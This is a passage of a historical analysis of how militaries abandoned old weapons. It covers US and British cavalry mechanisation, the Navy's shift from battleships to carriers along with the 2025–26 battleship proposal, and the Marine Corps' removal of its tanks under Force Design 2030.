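In March 1942 the Army abolished the posts of Chief of Cavalry and the other combat branch chiefs as it reorganised for war. Herr went on arguing for modernised horse cavalry until he died in 1955.

The 26th Cavalry, which had American officers and Filipino soldiers, was the only American horse unit to fight in the Second World War. It met the Japanese invasion of the Philippines on horseback, and its army surrendered on the Bataan peninsula in April 1942. Other cavalry regiments fought on foot in Asia and the Pacific, or went to Europe as armoured or scouting units. A few units in the United States kept their horses until 1944.

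The branch's earlier choices left its scouting units poorly prepared for combat. After 1940 reconnaissance was the only task left to mechanised cavalry, and the Army equipped it lightly for that task. Nowowiejski shows that in Europe these units had to fight much as cavalry always had, with too few soldiers and weapons that were too light.

Congress formally ended the cavalry in the Army Reorganization Act of 1950, which merged it into a new armour branch. *Army Combat Branches*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the act's description of the new branch as "a continuation of the cavalry". In 1951 *Armor*, the magazine of the officers' Armor Association, likewise described the association as a continuation of the Cavalry Association founded in 1885.

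### Britain converts its regiments

The British army offered its cavalry continuity much earlier, by mechanising mounted regiments under their old names from the late 1920s. It had also kept its Tank Corps after 1918, which gave the tank a permanent group of advocates.

Mechanisation started slowly. In 1926 a War Office committee under Lieutenant-General Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd asked 52 officers, 33 of them cavalrymen, how much cavalry the army needed. Seventeen respondents wanted to keep the cavalry at its existing strength, and only four thought the cavalry division unnecessary. The committee accepted that the cavalry would eventually mechanise but thought it was too soon, and it recommended that troopers keep either the sword or the lance. In October 1927, after months of argument, the government approved converting two regiments to armoured cars.

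Evans (2011), in *The British Cavalry 1920-1940*, identifies 1934 as the year mechanisation changed from a possibility to a certainty. That year a government committee began reviewing the gaps in Britain's defences. Montgomery-Massingberd, then the professional head of the army, proposed a Mobile Division with a mechanised cavalry brigade, and the 3rd Hussars began a trial with motor vehicles. By September 1936 the Secretary of State for War had approved the mechanisation of the cavalry. That November the War Office decided that every mechanised cavalry regiment would have light tanks.

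In September 1938 the army's leaders agreed to put these regiments and the Royal Tank Corps into a single armoured corps, in which every regiment would keep its full title. The corps came into being in April 1939. When war broke out, nearly all the regular line regiments had converted or were converting. The main exceptions were the Royal Dragoons and the Royal Scots Greys in Palestine. The American cavalry then had two mechanised regiments.

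Officers continued to resist after conversion, but they now defended the mounted regiment's customs rather than the regiment itself. In 1935 the Inspector of Cavalry urged the War Office to give mechanised cavalrymen special clothing. In May 1939 the Director of Military Training wanted every officer in the tank and mechanised cavalry regiments to have a horse, partly because he feared that young men would not otherwise join the cavalry. The army's leaders agreed only to keep the existing allotment of horses for three years.

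A concession of that kind does far less harm than a refusal to convert. Searle argues, however, that conversion did greater, less obvious harm, because the need to find suitable work for cavalry regiments helped steer the army towards light scouting tanks and away from a sound medium tank. A divisional cavalry regiment in January 1939 had 28 tanks, armed only with machine guns. Its training pamphlet advised crews who met heavier enemy tanks to lure them towards friendly anti-tank guns. Searle accepts that a shortage of money and technical difficulties also held back the medium tank.

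Conversion alone does not explain Britain's lead over the United States either, because British ministers faced a rearming Germany nearby from 1934, while the US Army did not feel comparable pressure until 1940. Still, as with new rifles, change was faster where existing units received the new weapon, though such units may then try to use it in the old way.

### Why the Soviet army kept its horses

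Some armies kept cavalry because they had good uses for it. Stephen Badsey, another contributor to Black's collection, reports that the Soviet army planned in the 1920s to send cavalry and tanks together through gaps in the enemy's line. The army dropped these mixed groups in 1939 but revived them in November 1941, when it was short of tanks. The number of Soviet cavalry divisions reached almost 100 in 1942 and then fell as tanks and trucks became available. The last mixed group fought in Manchuria in August 1945.

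The Soviet army used horses even though its planners understood tank warfare, which they had studied more thoroughly than almost anyone. Horses were much cheaper. By a US Army estimate from the 1930s, the price of one armoured car would pay for ten four-man horse patrols, and the price of one tank for a hundred. An army that needed many mobile soldiers quickly could not ignore that difference in cost.

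### Reactionaries or realists?

The familiar picture of stubborn cavalrymen comes largely from their opponents. J. F. C. Fuller, the leading British advocate of the tank, alleged that a "cavalry ring" was working against mechanisation, and Basil Liddell Hart, a military journalist, spread similar views to a wide public. Some of the supporting stories were false. Evans explains that at the French village of Monchy-le-Preux the cavalry arrived at a gallop, dismounted and took the village on foot after a hard fight, but David Lloyd George, the wartime prime minister, described them in his memoirs as hopelessly charging machine guns. Katzenbach's article then introduced the picture of stubborn cavalrymen to political science.

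Badsey is one of several historians who dispute the view that cavalry officers' resistance was the main obstacle to mechanisation. He argues that by the early 1920s the question was when tanks would replace cavalry, not whether, and that the timing in each country depended much more on national policy and strategy than on the few truly incorrigible officers. The British cavalry's own manual of 1920 stated that aircraft, fast tanks and motorised infantry might take over some of its duties. The revisionists' evidence from doctrine, budgets and comparisons between armies shows that there were sound reasons for keeping some horsemen in the 1920s. It is weaker on what officers did once those reasons began to disappear.

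Searle disputes the revision, using letters, committee papers and memoirs to show how often senior officers accepted mechanisation in principle but postponed it, and how closely they tied the horse to polo, hunting and service in India. In 1927 Field Marshal Allenby was still writing that cavalry under a good leader could use cold steel to deadly effect. Such papers are strong evidence of what officers wanted but weaker evidence of what difference it made, and Searle describes the cavalry's influence as an indirect "ripple effect".

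Evans takes a position between the two, concluding that the cavalry neither held back mechanisation nor advanced it. Using recorded interviews with former soldiers, he found, unexpectedly, that the younger officers of the 1920s and 1930s were the most devoted to the horse, while longer-serving officers were committed to modernisation. If this is right, waiting for the older officers to retire would not have sped up mechanisation much.

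American cavalry officers also appear to have been divided. According to Hayes, Bielakowski sorts them into traditionalists, modernisers, pragmatists who kept quiet, and one compromiser, George Patton, who encouraged both sides. Tedesco finds that most cavalrymen were between the extremes and understood that the horse was losing its military value. In his view, the chiefs of cavalry failed to lead them because they put the unity of the branch first. A chief who pressed for conversion risked splitting the branch while others in the Army were already attacking it.

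The evidence suggests that money and poor machines explain most of the American delay up to the mid-1930s. Congress then added about two years by blocking the second regiment. After 1938, when technology and industry were no longer convincing obstacles, the main cause was resistance from the branch's leadership, which lasted about two years until Marshall acted. By this estimate, attachment to the horse delayed the change by a few years rather than twenty, but the estimate is rough because a cavalry that wanted tanks more might have asked for more money earlier.

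### The four dates

The dates below are for the US and British armies. Britain appears because it took the other route, converting its old units.

| | US Army | British army |
|---|---|---|
| First use of tanks in battle | September 1918 | September 1916 |
| Decision to replace the horse | June 1940 | By September 1936 |
| Changeover | December 1941 | April 1939 |
| Last retirement | April 1942 in battle, 1944 at home | 1941–42 |

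The United States took almost 22 years from first using tanks to deciding to replace horse cavalry with armour. It had changed over about 18 months later, when it entered the war with armoured units as its main mobile force. Its last mounted unit to fight was gone four months after that, and the last horses at home were gone by 1944. The British army took 20 years to decide, about two and a half to change over and roughly another two or three to finish. Counting from the first tanks in any army adds two years to the American figures.

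The decision date is the most debatable. Using MacArthur's order of May 1931, which described a mostly mechanised cavalry, would shorten the first interval to less than 13 years and lengthen the second to more than ten. June 1940 is the better choice because the 1931 order came with almost no money and no power to make regiments convert. Marshall's order did not mention horses, but it took away the cavalry's claim to be the Army's mobile arm, and the mounted regiments did not last long without it. The cavalry legally remained a branch until 1950, eight years after its last fight on horseback.

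## Case history: from battleship to aircraft carrier

The US Navy began moving from battleships to aircraft carriers at about the same time the Army began moving from horses to tanks. The Navy took about as long to decide, but it kept its old weapon for decades longer.

A battleship was a large armoured warship with the heaviest guns afloat, and for the first decades of the twentieth century navies judged one another by how many they had. An aircraft carrier fights with aircraft flown from its deck. By 1941 carriers could strike from much further away than battleships. Trent Hone (2009), in *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific*, shows that American battle plans treated anything beyond 27,000 yards, about 15 miles, as extreme range for a battleship's guns. Will Edwards notes in a history of American carrier forces that the Japanese carriers were 274 miles from Pearl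 Harbor when their aircraft bombed it that December.

### The first carriers and the Washington Treaty, 1918–1922

Britain built the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, HMS Argus. Admiral Beatty, who commanded the British fleet, hoped to launch a carrier strike on the German fleet at anchor, but Argus was still on sea trials when the war ended in November 1918. According to Invention & Technology's *How They Got Planes On Ship*, Britain had developed carriers mainly in response to German Zeppelin airships, so carriers had no clear mission once the Zeppelins were gone.

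The US Navy commissioned its first carrier, the Langley, in March 1922. It was a small, slow, converted coal ship that the Navy used mostly for experiments. The next two American carriers, which resulted from an arms-control agreement, were far more capable.

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty in February 1922. It capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. The treaty also halted nearly all new construction of capital ships for ten years. Carriers had a separate allowance of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. A country could convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each.

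The United States had several half-built battlecruisers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. It finished two of them as the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which entered service in late 1927.

The treaty and its successor, signed in London in 1930, also kept the United States from starting new battleships until 1937, so for fifteen years carriers did not compete with them for construction money. Japan was allowed fewer battleships, so it had a stronger reason to look for alternatives. *Passing the Baton*, a history of the carrier in the Asian war, credits the two treaties with pushing the Japanese navy towards air power. The negotiators wanted to stop a battleship race, and the benefit to carriers was largely a side effect.

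Carriers still had to compete with the rest of the fleet for a small budget. A contributor to the U.S. Naval Institute (1928), the professional society of American naval officers, warned that if the Navy wanted more aircraft and aviators, it would have to accept fewer guns and gunnery officers.

### Preparing the change in peacetime

In 1921 the Navy gained a Bureau of Aeronautics. Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, was its first chief and ran it until he died in an airship crash in 1933. The bureau handled aircraft design, flying personnel, tactics and funding. Edwards argues that this small office mattered a great deal because it let naval aviators defend their own interests. Unlike the Army's chiefs of infantry and cavalry, Moffett had no older weapon to protect.

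Moffett also opposed a separate flying corps and kept aviators in the same promotion system as other naval officers, so that they could compete for senior commands. A 1926 law reserved command of carriers and naval air stations for officers with flying qualifications, which gave ambitious officers a reason to qualify, even late in their careers. Ernest King, later the wartime head of the Navy, earned his pilot's wings at 48. William Halsey, who later commanded carriers and then a fleet in the Pacific, earned his at 52.

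Rosen's theory requires this kind of promotion path, and it took about as long as he would expect. Edwards counts only two career aviators among the Navy's admirals just before Pearl Harbor, twenty years after the bureau opened. He leaves out King and Halsey because they learned to fly late in their careers. But officers like them gave the carriers senior commanders years before the career aviators were old enough to fill that role.

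Naval officers also had to work out what carriers were good for without a war to test them. At the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, they played war games with model ships, which included air strikes in the 1920s. Officers learned from these games that battleships fire continuously and wear each other down over time, but a carrier's aircraft drop all their bombs within minutes and then need hours to return, refuel and rearm. The number of aircraft that can take off together therefore matters more than the number aboard.

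An invented example shows why. Suppose that one bomber in ten hits its target and that three hits wreck a carrier's flight deck. Two carriers with 30 bombers each find each other at the same moment. The first launches all 30 together and can expect three hits. The second can launch only ten at a time, so it can expect one hit from its first group, and its flight deck is wrecked before the second group takes off. The first carrier wins easily, even though both have the same number of bombers.

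Captain Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and applied this reasoning on the Langley. Its crew learned to launch and land aircraft faster, and to park some at one end of the deck while others landed at the other. Within a few years the ship operated about 40 aircraft, up from about a dozen.

By 1941 American carriers had one attack aircraft for every 537 tons of ship, while British carriers had one for every 1,430 tons. Edwards attributes the gap to the bureau's insistence on aircraft and engines designed for carriers. The American habit of parking aircraft on deck and the heavy armour of the newest British carriers probably also explain part of it.

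The fleet also held large annual exercises, called Fleet Problems. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Marcus Jones, 2026) describes two surprise mock attacks from these exercises, one by aircraft from the Saratoga on the Panama Canal in 1929 and one by aircraft from the Lexington on Pearl Harbor in 1932. The official evaluations were cautious and concentrated on what had gone wrong. In 1939 King, himself an aviator, was still warning against using carriers for sustained strikes.

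The exercises also gave officers little practice in using several carriers together. For much of the period the Navy had only two large carriers, and it regularly put them on opposite sides, so officers learned how one carrier might fight another.

Some of the caution was justified. Before radar, a carrier's best protection was to stay hidden, because an enemy who found it first could disable it with one strike. Edwards blames much of the delay on battleship officers, known as the "Gun Club", but concludes that they had correctly identified the carrier's critical weakness. The Navy had no good solution until it fitted radar to the Yorktown in 1940 and learned from British experience to direct defending fighters from the ship.

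### The fleet of 1941

A postwar essayist for the U.S. Naval Institute wrote that the prewar American fleet had 15 battleships and 6 carriers. Jones counts 7 carriers before Pearl Harbor, including the Hornet, commissioned in October 1941. Two new battleships had also joined the fleet in the spring of 1941.

Battle plans still centred on the battleships. In the standard formation they steamed in a line in the middle, with cruisers and destroyers on each flank and the carriers on the side away from the enemy. Commanders chose from a set of coded plans. "1L", for example, meant steaming in the same direction as the enemy's line and firing at long range, between 21,000 and 27,000 yards. "2M" meant steaming in the opposite direction at medium range. Carriers had important work, such as scouting, attacking enemy carriers and protecting the battleships from air attack, but the aim was to destroy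 the enemy's line of battleships.

The Navy's orders for new ships had moved further toward carriers than its plans had. In July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress authorised 18 carriers and 7 battleships in a single law. Carriers take years to build, so the Navy could not have put a large carrier fleet to sea in 1943 and 1944 without orders placed before Pearl Harbor.

### From Pearl Harbor to the fast carrier force, 1941–1944

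On 7 December 1941 six Japanese carriers sent more than 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor in two waves. They sank or damaged eight battleships and eleven other vessels. The American carriers were not in the harbour, so they became the Pacific Fleet's main striking force by default. Three days later land-based Japanese aircraft sank a British battleship and a battlecruiser at sea off Malaya.

Thomas Hone (2013) argues in *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II* that the doctrine in force at the time of Pearl Harbor did not allow the U.S. Navy to simply substitute carriers for its lost battleships. He calls the popular story that it did so a myth.

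The fighting of 1942 supports him. At Midway in June the Americans sank four Japanese carriers and lost one, but they owed much of that victory to intelligence that the Japanese were coming, and their dive-bomber squadrons coordinated poorly. After Midway, King forbade carriers to operate in groups until more escort ships were available. In the battles around Guadalcanal that autumn, carriers fought singly or in loose pairs, with improvised communications and unreliable direction of their fighters. The Navy lost the Wasp and the Hornet in that campaign, and by the end of October it had lost four of its seven prewar carriers. Rear Admiral Osborne Hardison, who had been captain of the damaged Enterprise, wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine".

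Opinion about the battleship changed faster than the Navy's organisation. In December 1942 an essayist for the U.S. Naval Institute (1942) judged that the battleship's role as the winner of sea battles had "practically vanished". But in the spring of 1943, according to Jones, the Navy still had no definitive guidance on how to organise a formation of several carriers.

In April 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, set up a board to revise its instructions. The officers read combat reports, interviewed men returning from battle, and went well beyond their orders by writing a new tactical manual, known as PAC 10. Before the war, each squadron commander had worked out his own methods for small actions and drilled his ships in them. That failed when the Navy had to combine ships in haste, as it did off Guadalcanal in November 1942. PAC 10 gave every ship the same methods,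 so a carrier or destroyer could leave one group, join another and fight immediately.

New ships arrived at the same time. Several carriers now sailed together, with radar, better radios and a compartment on each ship where officers tracked aircraft in the area. By early 1944 the main carrier force, Task Force 58, was the centre of the Pacific Fleet.

Jones emphasises that this outcome was not inevitable and that individual admirals pushed it through. Edwards puts more weight on resistance from battleship officers and on the shortage of ships and aviator admirals. The evidence fits a combination of the two accounts. Peacetime work had given the Navy trained pilots, good aircraft and ships on order, but it needed about eighteen months of war to learn how to use carriers together.

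### What the battleships still did

Trent Hone also disputes the popular idea that carriers made prewar planning worthless. The Navy kept its basic tactical principles, such as concentrating force and attacking with all types of weapon together, but changed how it applied them. Admirals also put the new fast battleships into the carrier task forces as escorts, because they still thought carriers were vulnerable to enemy surface ships.

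This was a problem because battleships fight best in a group and the carrier groups often operated far apart. The US Navy therefore brought the battleships together again when a major battle seemed likely. At the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, seven fast battleships formed their own line ahead of the carriers. Their commander, Willis Lee, declined to seek a night battle with the Japanese fleet because his ships had trained together too little.

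An essayist for the U.S. Naval Institute (1946) described older battleships guarding the most important Atlantic convoys against German warships, but judged their work with landing forces in Europe and the Pacific far more important. They could shell a defended coast for days, even in weather too bad for carrier aircraft to fly. In October 1944, six U.S. battleships fought a Japanese force at Surigao Strait, the last battle in which battleships fired on one another. Five of the six had been at Pearl Harbor during the 1941 attack. Rountree (2023) concludes in *The Final Countdown?* that the wartime fleet succeeded by using its battleships and carriers together.

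James FitzSimonds argues in the *Journal of Military History* that battleships remained central to naval power in the Pacific even in 1944 and 1945. The Diplomat's *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (2020) summarises his case that carrier aircraft could not reliably sink or even damage a battleship at sea, or in a harbour whose defenders were ready. Very few battleships, he says, were lost to carrier aircraft alone, all of them in 1944 and 1945, when the Americans had an enormous advantage. He concludes that admirals on both sides could have used their battleships more boldly.

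The Diplomat accepts that both navies probably held their battleships back too much in the Solomon Islands but argues that FitzSimonds overstates his case. Carrier aircraft could damage a battleship for submarines and other ships to finish off, whereas battleships had almost no way of sinking a carrier. Two German battleships did sink the British carrier HMS Glorious with gunfire in June 1940, but such encounters were rare because a carrier's aircraft would normally find the enemy long before it came within gun range. The stronger objection is that no major navy kept building battleships for long after the war. If they had still been central, at least one of the victors would have had reason to continue.

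FitzSimonds's evidence is more useful for dating the shift from battleships to carriers than for arguing that it didn't happen. If carrier aircraft could not reliably sink battleships until 1944, the admirals who still planned around battleships in 1939 had judged the aircraft of the time correctly.

### Britain and Japan

Britain initially led in carrier aviation but lost that lead. From 1918 the new Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft that flew from British carriers, and the Royal Navy did not regain full control until 1939. Naval aviators had no bureau of their own and had to compete for money within an air force that cared more about bombers. British carriers still achieved a great deal early in the Second World War, but with few and often outdated aircraft.

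Japan's navy learned from the war in China, which began in 1937, to concentrate its carriers for attack and mutual defence. In 1941 it put them under a single command, the First Air Fleet, about two years before the United States did something similar. But Japan relied on surprise and speed to protect its carriers, without radar to direct its fighters, and this failed at Midway. It also trained too few pilots to replace its losses. Japan had not abandoned the battleship either. The Yamato, the largest ever built, entered service nine days after Pearl Harbor.

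All three navies therefore kept battleships at the centre of their plans until the war. They differed mainly in how well prepared their carriers were when it began, and Britain's experience suggests that an early start helps little if nobody with influence is responsible for the new weapon.

### The battleship after the carriers took over

The US Navy never issued an order replacing battleships with carriers. It came closest in July 1943, when it cancelled the five Montana-class battleships, the largest it had ever planned, to free steel and shipyards for carriers and landing craft. It stopped work on two unfinished Iowa-class battleships at the end of the war. Britain completed its last battleship in 1946 and then dropped its plans for more. The Soviet Union still planned to build battleships in the early 1950s but gave up after Stalin died.

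By the 1950s most navies had found that even running an existing battleship cost more than it was worth. The US Navy had 25 at the end of the Second World War, 17 in service or reserve by 1950, and only the four Iowa-class ships by the early 1960s. The Navy kept bringing those four back. They shelled the coast in the Korean War, and the New Jersey shelled the coast of Vietnam in 1968 and 1969. In the 1980s the Reagan administration armed all four with cruise missiles and returned them to service as part of a plan to enlarge the fleet, and two of them fought in the Gulf War of 1991.

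After the Missouri's final retirement, Marines and some members of Congress still wanted heavy guns to support landings, and in 1996 Congress ordered the Navy to keep two battleships available for reactivation. The Navy did not strike the last two from its register until 2006.

### A new battleship class, 2025–2026

On 22 December 2025 President Trump announced that the Navy would build battleships again, first two and then eight more. *Bluenami is coming for Trump's ill-conceived defence plans* (Felstead, 2026) reports that by the next month the Navy was talking about 15 ships over 30 years and perhaps 25 in all. The first design was for a ship of at least 35,000 tons, about three and a half times the size of the Navy's standard destroyer.

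The new ships would share little with the Missouri except their size and name. They would carry 128 missile cells, hypersonic missiles, nuclear-armed cruise missiles, lasers and a rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force. The Navy says they would defend carrier groups or lead their own formations, according to Columbia Gorge News. Critics think the Navy is repeating an old mistake. Emma Salisbury of the Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that the ship goes against the Navy's own move towards smaller, dispersed and uncrewed vessels.

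The design changed within months. The Navy's May 2026 shipbuilding plan made the ships nuclear-powered, although senior officials had said earlier in the year that nuclear power would take too long and cost too much, as WorkBoat reported. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, told lawmakers that the ships would use the same reactor as the newest aircraft carrier, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

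The cost estimates rose too. In *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, estimated that 15 ships would cost about $275 billion, including $23 billion for the first. The Navy's estimate was $157 billion, but it left out the cost of nuclear propulsion, according to *Trump-class battleship could cost almost as much as an aircraft carrier* (Roza, 2026). The CBO's estimate averages $18.3 billion a ship, compared with $22.2 billion for a new carrier. The only American yard certified to build nuclear-powered surface ships is already late with three carriers, so building the battleships would probably delay carriers further.

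Congress was divided from the start. In June 2026 a House committee rejected an attempt to remove the first $1 billion by only 30 votes to 26, as Salem (2026), in *House authorizers retain battleship funding, but want nuclear-power report*, recorded. Roll Call's *Bipartisan headwinds buffet $1B ‘anomaly’ for Trump battleship* (2026) describes where the bills stood in July:

- The House appropriations bill provided the $1 billion, but the committee complained that the Navy had not finished the design or settled what the ship had to do.
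- The House authorisation bill approved the money but barred a contract for the first ship until the Navy Secretary certified that its weapons were mature enough.
- The Senate's authorisation bill approved none of it.

Republicans controlled all the committees that wrote these bills. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. Their leaders on the armed services committees oppose the ship. Walsh (2026), in *Some of Trump's defense priorities are likely to die*, reported in December that the ship faced opposition in both the outgoing and the new Congress. The Navy had planned to buy the first ship in 2028.

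The plan shows that announcing a programme is enough for a president to reopen the question of a weapon 34 years after the last one retired. It is weak evidence that armed forces can bring back an abandoned weapon, because the Navy has not bought a ship and may never do so. The reactivations of the 1950s and 1980s are much better evidence, since those ships went back to sea and fought, but they were also far easier because the hulls already existed.

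### The four dates

| | Event | Date | Time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | The Langley enters service | March 1922 | |
| Decision | The Navy cancels the Montana class | July 1943 | 21 years |
| Changeover | Task Force 58 becomes the centre of the Pacific Fleet | Early 1944 | About 6 months |
| Last retirement | The Missouri retires for the last time | March 1992 | 48 years |

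Starting from the Argus instead of the Langley would add more than three years to the first interval. The decision date is the least certain, because the Navy cancelled future battleships without ordering the removal of existing ones, and it commissioned two more in 1944. July 1940 is a possible alternative, since Congress then ordered more than twice as many carriers as battleships, but ordering both added carriers to the fleet without replacing battleships.

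The last date depends on whether a ship in reserve counts as abandoned. When the Wisconsin left active service in March 1958, the Navy had no working battleship for the first time in more than sixty years. If ships in reserve count as abandoned, the last interval is 14 years.

The first two intervals are close to those of the American cavalry, though the Navy changed over faster. Battleship officers gave way more easily than the Chief of Cavalry, perhaps because they had less to lose. They belonged to the same promotion system as the aviators and could still command cruisers, fleets and carrier forces. Raymond Spruance, who commanded the fleet that included Task Force 58 in the summer of 1944, had never qualified as a pilot.

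The last interval differs mainly because a navy can store a battleship with little upkeep. It can seal the ship, leave it at a pier with a small caretaker crew and recall it decades later, whereas a cavalry regiment without work still needs men, feed and stables every day. Once carriers had taken over, keeping battleships in storage did not threaten anyone's budget or career, so few officers had a strong reason to insist on scrapping them.

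## Case history: the US Marine Corps gives up its tanks

The Marine Corps gave up its tanks in about a year, then waited much longer for the missiles, drones and ships it wanted instead. By contrast, the US Army kept its horses, and the Navy its battleships, for years after their replacements were in service.

### The order and the cuts, 2019–2021

General David Berger became commandant, the head of the Marine Corps, in July 2019, after a year in charge of designing its future units. In his planning guidance that month, he favoured cheap, plentiful equipment over a few expensive items and offered to give up units in exchange for modernisation money. Gonzales recounts that the council that decides what equipment the Corps needs ordered the first large removals late in 2019.

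On 23 March 2020 the Corps announced Force Design 2030, a ten-year plan to prepare mainly for a war with China in the western Pacific. Marines had spent most of the previous two decades fighting on land in Iraq and Afghanistan. General David Berger, the Corps' commandant, now wanted small groups to move between temporary bases on islands, find enemy ships and sink them with missiles. The Corps calls this sea denial, which means stopping an enemy from using an area of sea without necessarily controlling it. A tank weighing around 60 tons is hard to land on a small island and cannot sink a distant warship. Berger concluded that tanks did not suit the Corps' most important future tasks and that the Army could provide tanks when Marines needed them.

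Tanks were only part of the plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Marine Corps Force Design Initiative* (2025), the Corps intended to:

- close all its tank battalions, law-enforcement battalions and bridging companies;
- reduce its cannon batteries from 21 to 5;
- reduce its infantry battalions from 24 to 21, and make each of them smaller;
- reduce its amphibious vehicle companies from 6 to 4;
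- close several aircraft squadrons;
- shrink by 12,000 people by 2030.

The tanks went first. In April 2021 Berger reported that the Corps had removed all of them from its inventory. That was slightly premature, because the last active-duty tank battalion closed in May. By November 2021 the only tanks the Army had not yet received were aboard ships that store Marine equipment near possible war zones. The Corps expected to take a few more years to hand those over, so it would still own some tanks well after it had stopped fighting with them.

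The Corps also gave up more than 5,500 pieces of equipment in 2020, worth $494 million. Much of it was water and fuel systems, floodlights and similar gear. Deborah Olson, who managed the programme, said the Corps had built up these stocks for its large bases in Iraq and Afghanistan and no longer needed them. Few officers' careers depend on such equipment, so the tanks are a better test of how willing Marines were to part with weapons.

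### Why it took only a year

Lieutenant General Karsten Heckl, who ran the Corps' combat development, told Defense One (2023) that Marines are "small enough that we can be agile, and quick". But size cannot fully explain the Corps' speed, because the Regular Army between the world wars was smaller than today's Marine Corps of about 170,000 people and still took more than twenty years to decide to give up the horse.

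A better explanation is who held authority over the old weapon. The Army's cavalry had its own chief, Herr, whom Marshall had needed to persuade to give up soldiers. Marine tank crews were few and had no such protector. Their officers answered to Berger, the commandant, so he had no rival general to persuade.

Other Marines, such as those in infantry and aviation, also had something to gain, because the Corps expected to spend the savings on new equipment. By April 2021 it had used some of the money for long-endurance drones. Nobody had guaranteed the money, though. In December 2021 Berger told an audience at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the Pentagon and Congress now had to decide whether to back a service that had already shed its old equipment. If they did not, he warned, the Corps would be "left in a lurch".

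The Army's willingness to take the tanks removed another obstacle. The Army used them to modernise its own armoured units, and the Corps avoided the cost of storing and scrapping them. The transfer also weakened the obvious objection that the country would lose the tanks.

Congress did not block the plan, although it has often forbidden the services to retire aircraft. The plan followed the Pentagon's strategy, which put competition with China and Russia first. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that lawmakers praised Berger at hearings, and groups of senators and representatives wrote to the appropriators in May 2022 and May 2023 asking them to fund the plan. Local interest in keeping the tanks was probably weaker than usual too, because the two active tank battalions were stationed at large bases that stayed open and the Army kept buying tanks from the same factory.

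These conditions rarely occur together. Another service could transfer its equipment as the Marines did, but few service chiefs who want to remove a weapon face a group as small as the Marine tank crews.

### The retired generals

The strongest opposition came from retired generals, who no longer had any authority over the Corps. By spring 2022 more than two dozen of them were campaigning against the plan and pressing Congress to stop it. They included every living former commandant, the former defence secretary Jim Mattis, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Joseph Dunford, and John Kelly, a former White House chief of staff.

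Their campaign became prominent almost a year after the last active-duty tank battalion had closed. They could still hope to save cannon and aircraft, but bringing back tanks would have meant getting them back from the Army and retraining crews who had changed jobs or left. Herr, by contrast, had been able to refuse while the cavalry still had its horses. By acting quickly, Berger had made the decision harder to reverse.

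The generals' main complaint was about combined arms, the use of infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper argued that the Corps would lose this ability without tanks and most of its cannon. Other critics pointed out that Marines are often the first American troops sent to a crisis, and that the next one might not be on a Pacific island. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that the new concepts were unproven and that a force built for an island campaign might do badly in a different kind of war. This worry was realistic, since Marine tanks had supported infantry in the streets of Fallujah, Iraq, in 2004. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the writer Bing West, a former Marine, cited the war in arguing that the redesigned Corps would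 be less able to fight in cities.

The critics also objected to how Berger had made the decision. They said that a small group had worked out the plan largely in secret and that the Corps' leaders did not listen. Heckl disputed the claim that leaders did not listen, citing the size of infantry battalions. Berger had planned for 735 Marines in each, but experiments persuaded senior commanders that this was too few, and he accepted their recommendation of 811 without hesitation. This shows that he would listen to serving commanders about the size of a battalion, but it does not address the complaint of the retired generals, who wanted to reopen the decisions about tanks and artillery.

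Robert Work, a former Marine artillery officer and Deputy Secretary of Defense, replied to the critics in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2023. He argued that the changes were overdue because guided missiles had spread to many countries, and a force designed to land in large numbers and push inland was becoming too easy to find and hit.

Defenders of the plan also had precedents for much of what Berger proposed. In December 1941 Marines at Wake Island sank a Japanese destroyer with coastal guns, which is sea denial with older weapons. In the 1997 Hunter Warrior experiment, the Corps used small, scattered teams with sensors and drones to direct long-range fire. The commandant at the time, General Charles Krulak, later became one of Berger's critics. The Corps had also reduced its heavy units before. According to Defense Media Network, a review of its needs after the war in Afghanistan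 recommended cutting infantry battalions from 27 to 24, artillery battalions from nine to seven and armour companies from ten to eight.

Some parts of the plan had stronger precedents than others. Marines had long practised fighting in small groups and defending islands against ships, and they had operated with fewer heavy units for about a decade. But the earlier review kept eight of the ten armour companies, so the critics were right to treat giving up every tank as a new step.

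The plan had not been tried in battle when the generals objected, and it has not been tried since. The same problem held up the debate over cavalry, when each side interpreted exercises as it liked, but the Corps made the change first and argued afterwards. Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 2024 by ordering an independent review of the plan, but it did not halt the changes. The Congressional Research Service found no similar order in the next two acts.

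### Waiting for the replacements

The Corps based its new force on the littoral regiment, a unit of about 1,800 to 2,000 Marines and sailors designed to fight from islands and coasts. Each regiment has an air defence battalion, a supply battalion, and an infantry battalion with an anti-ship missile battery. The Corps converted its first regiment, the 3rd Marines in Hawaii, in March 2022.

The regiment's main weapon, a launcher called NMESIS, came later. It is a remotely operated truck that carries two Naval Strike Missiles, with a range of more than 130 nautical miles (about 240 kilometres). Marines fired one at a target at sea in an exercise off Hawaii in 2021, but the regiment did not formally receive the system until 26 November 2024, according to Defense Daily's *3rd Marine Littoral Regiment Receives First Ground-Based Anti-Ship Missile System* (2024). The Corps had declared the regiment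 ready for a first, limited use eleven months earlier, in December 2023.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Force Design Update* (2025) instead dates the first six launchers to 2023. Both dates may be right, because the regiment spent months testing launchers before formally taking them over. The later date is the safer estimate of when the weapon was working. Even then, the Corps regarded these launchers as an early version that it would replace, according to Marine Corps Times' *This unit will be the next to field the Corps' ship-killing missile* (2025). The Corps does not expect each missile battery to have its full 18 launchers until fiscal year 2033.

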